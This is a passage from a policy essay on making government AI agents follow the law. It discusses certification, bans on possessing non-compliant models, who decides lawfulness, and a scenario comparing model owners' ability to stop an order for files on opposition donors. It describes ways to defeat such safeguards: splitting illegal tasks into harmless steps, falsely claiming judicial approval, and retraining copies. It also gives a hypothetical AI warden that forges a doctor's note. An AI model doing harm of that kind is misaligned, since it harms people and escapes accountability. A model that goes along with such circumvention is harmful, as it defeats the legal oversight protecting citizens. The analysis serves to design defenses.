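O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to show why punishment after the event is not enough. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay. If an AI warden forged the note in a state with strong immunity, nobody would be liable. The prisoner could not sue the AI, because it is not a "person" under the civil-rights statute. The medical staff would not be liable because they were deceived,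 and the state would be immune.

They therefore want agents to be tested before a government may deploy them. Courts could set aside decisions made by agents that don't follow the law, and chips could be designed not to run agents that lack a certificate. The law might also ban possession of agents that are not law-following, with some exceptions. This ban would address copying directly, because a copy that a ministry had retrained to ignore the law would be illegal even before anyone used it. But the executive usually decides whether to prosecute its own officials, and a strict ban on possession would be hard to combine with open weights, which anyone can retrain.

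A ministry could try to remove the training or get around it. It could split an illegal task into harmless-looking steps, or falsely tell the model that a judge had approved a search. The model would need a way to check warrants, and the auditor would need logs that show which steps belong to the same task.

Some dangerous orders are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may not suit actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. Amodei's example of purchased location records is such a case, because a law-following model would study the movements of millions of people if no law forbade it.

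More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, few of them disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. Some worried that giving legal duties to models would draw attention away from their developers. Ministers could likewise draw attention away from themselves by telling parliament that the model had judged an order lawful. The statute should state that a model's compliance is no defence for the person who gave the order.

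### Who decides what is lawful

A model that relied on its own reading of the law might reach very unusual conclusions and act on them in thousands of offices at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the model predict what a court would decide. But many rules that bind the executive will probably never come before a court, so there may be little to base a prediction on. The prediction would also have to exclude the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon.

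In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which makes it policy to ensure presidential control of the whole executive branch. The order requires "so-called independent agencies" to submit significant regulations for White House review (Federal Register, 2025). It also makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties" (GovInfo).

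If a government model had to accept those opinions too, a memorandum from the attorney general could make it carry out almost any order. A model that ignored them would give engineers, or the judges whose rulings it followed, power over the president's subordinates. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require a model to ignore them without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. After *Slaughter*, a court might well rule that Congress could not.

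Relying on judges is also risky, because one district judge could change the behaviour of every government model with a single ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

A more modest design would leave hard questions to people. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI could stay out of ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. A civilian model could do the same when an order affected someone's rights and no court had accepted the government's legal theory. It would send a record to the auditor and return the task to a named official, who could be punished for carrying it out. This works only while the government still employs enough officials to take the work back and some of them are willing to refuse it.

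### An order to compile files on opposition donors

In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people who worked for or donated to George McGovern's presidential campaign. The White House wanted the IRS to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in his safe.

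A modern White House might order files on 2,000 opposition donors that combine their donations, tax returns, travel and social media posts. American law protects the confidentiality of tax returns, and the Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The Act makes an exception for authorised law enforcement, so the order might describe the donors as suspects in an inquiry into foreign money. The table shows what might happen under four kinds of model owner, assuming the tax service controls access to its own records.

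| Owner of the model | Who or what could stop the order | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The official who receives it; the tax service; the model, if it is law-following and the ministry has not retrained it | Ministry and tax staff; the auditor, if the logs leave the ministry |
| Public corporation | The official; the tax service; the corporation's board and engineers, if the ministry has to use the corporation's servers | The corporation's staff and auditor, or only ministry and tax staff if the ministry has its own copy |
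| University that publishes its weights | The official; the tax service; nobody at the university | Ministry and tax staff |
| International laboratory | The official; the tax service; the laboratory's staff, if they review how members use the model; other member states, if the ministry asks for the weights | The laboratory's staff and perhaps other governments |

The public corporation can protect the donors only if the ministry has to send its requests to the corporation's servers. An engineer may then notice 2,000 searches for tax returns, and the board can cut off access. If the ministry has its own copy, the corporation protects the donors no better than the university, whose researchers would never hear about the order. The university's openness prevents a government from secretly changing the published model, but it doesn't stop anyone who downloads the model from misusing it.

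To use the international laboratory's servers, the ministry would have to send citizens' tax returns to a body that other governments partly own, which would give it a defensible reason to ask for a copy of the model to run at home. Under Forethought's rule, six of the nine founders would have to agree, and some would ask what the copy was for. But a foreign government that guessed the purpose might use that knowledge as leverage in a trade negotiation instead of telling the donors.

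The tax service can stop the order no matter which of the four owners has the model, because no copy of the model contains the donors' tax returns. A law could let officials open those records only one person at a time, with a written reason and an entry in the auditor's log. That law would bind a ministry whichever model it had obtained, but it would not protect public information. Federal reports name everyone who gives a campaign more than $200, and many donors post about politics under their own names. A ministry could use those sources to build less detailed files with any model that did not refuse.
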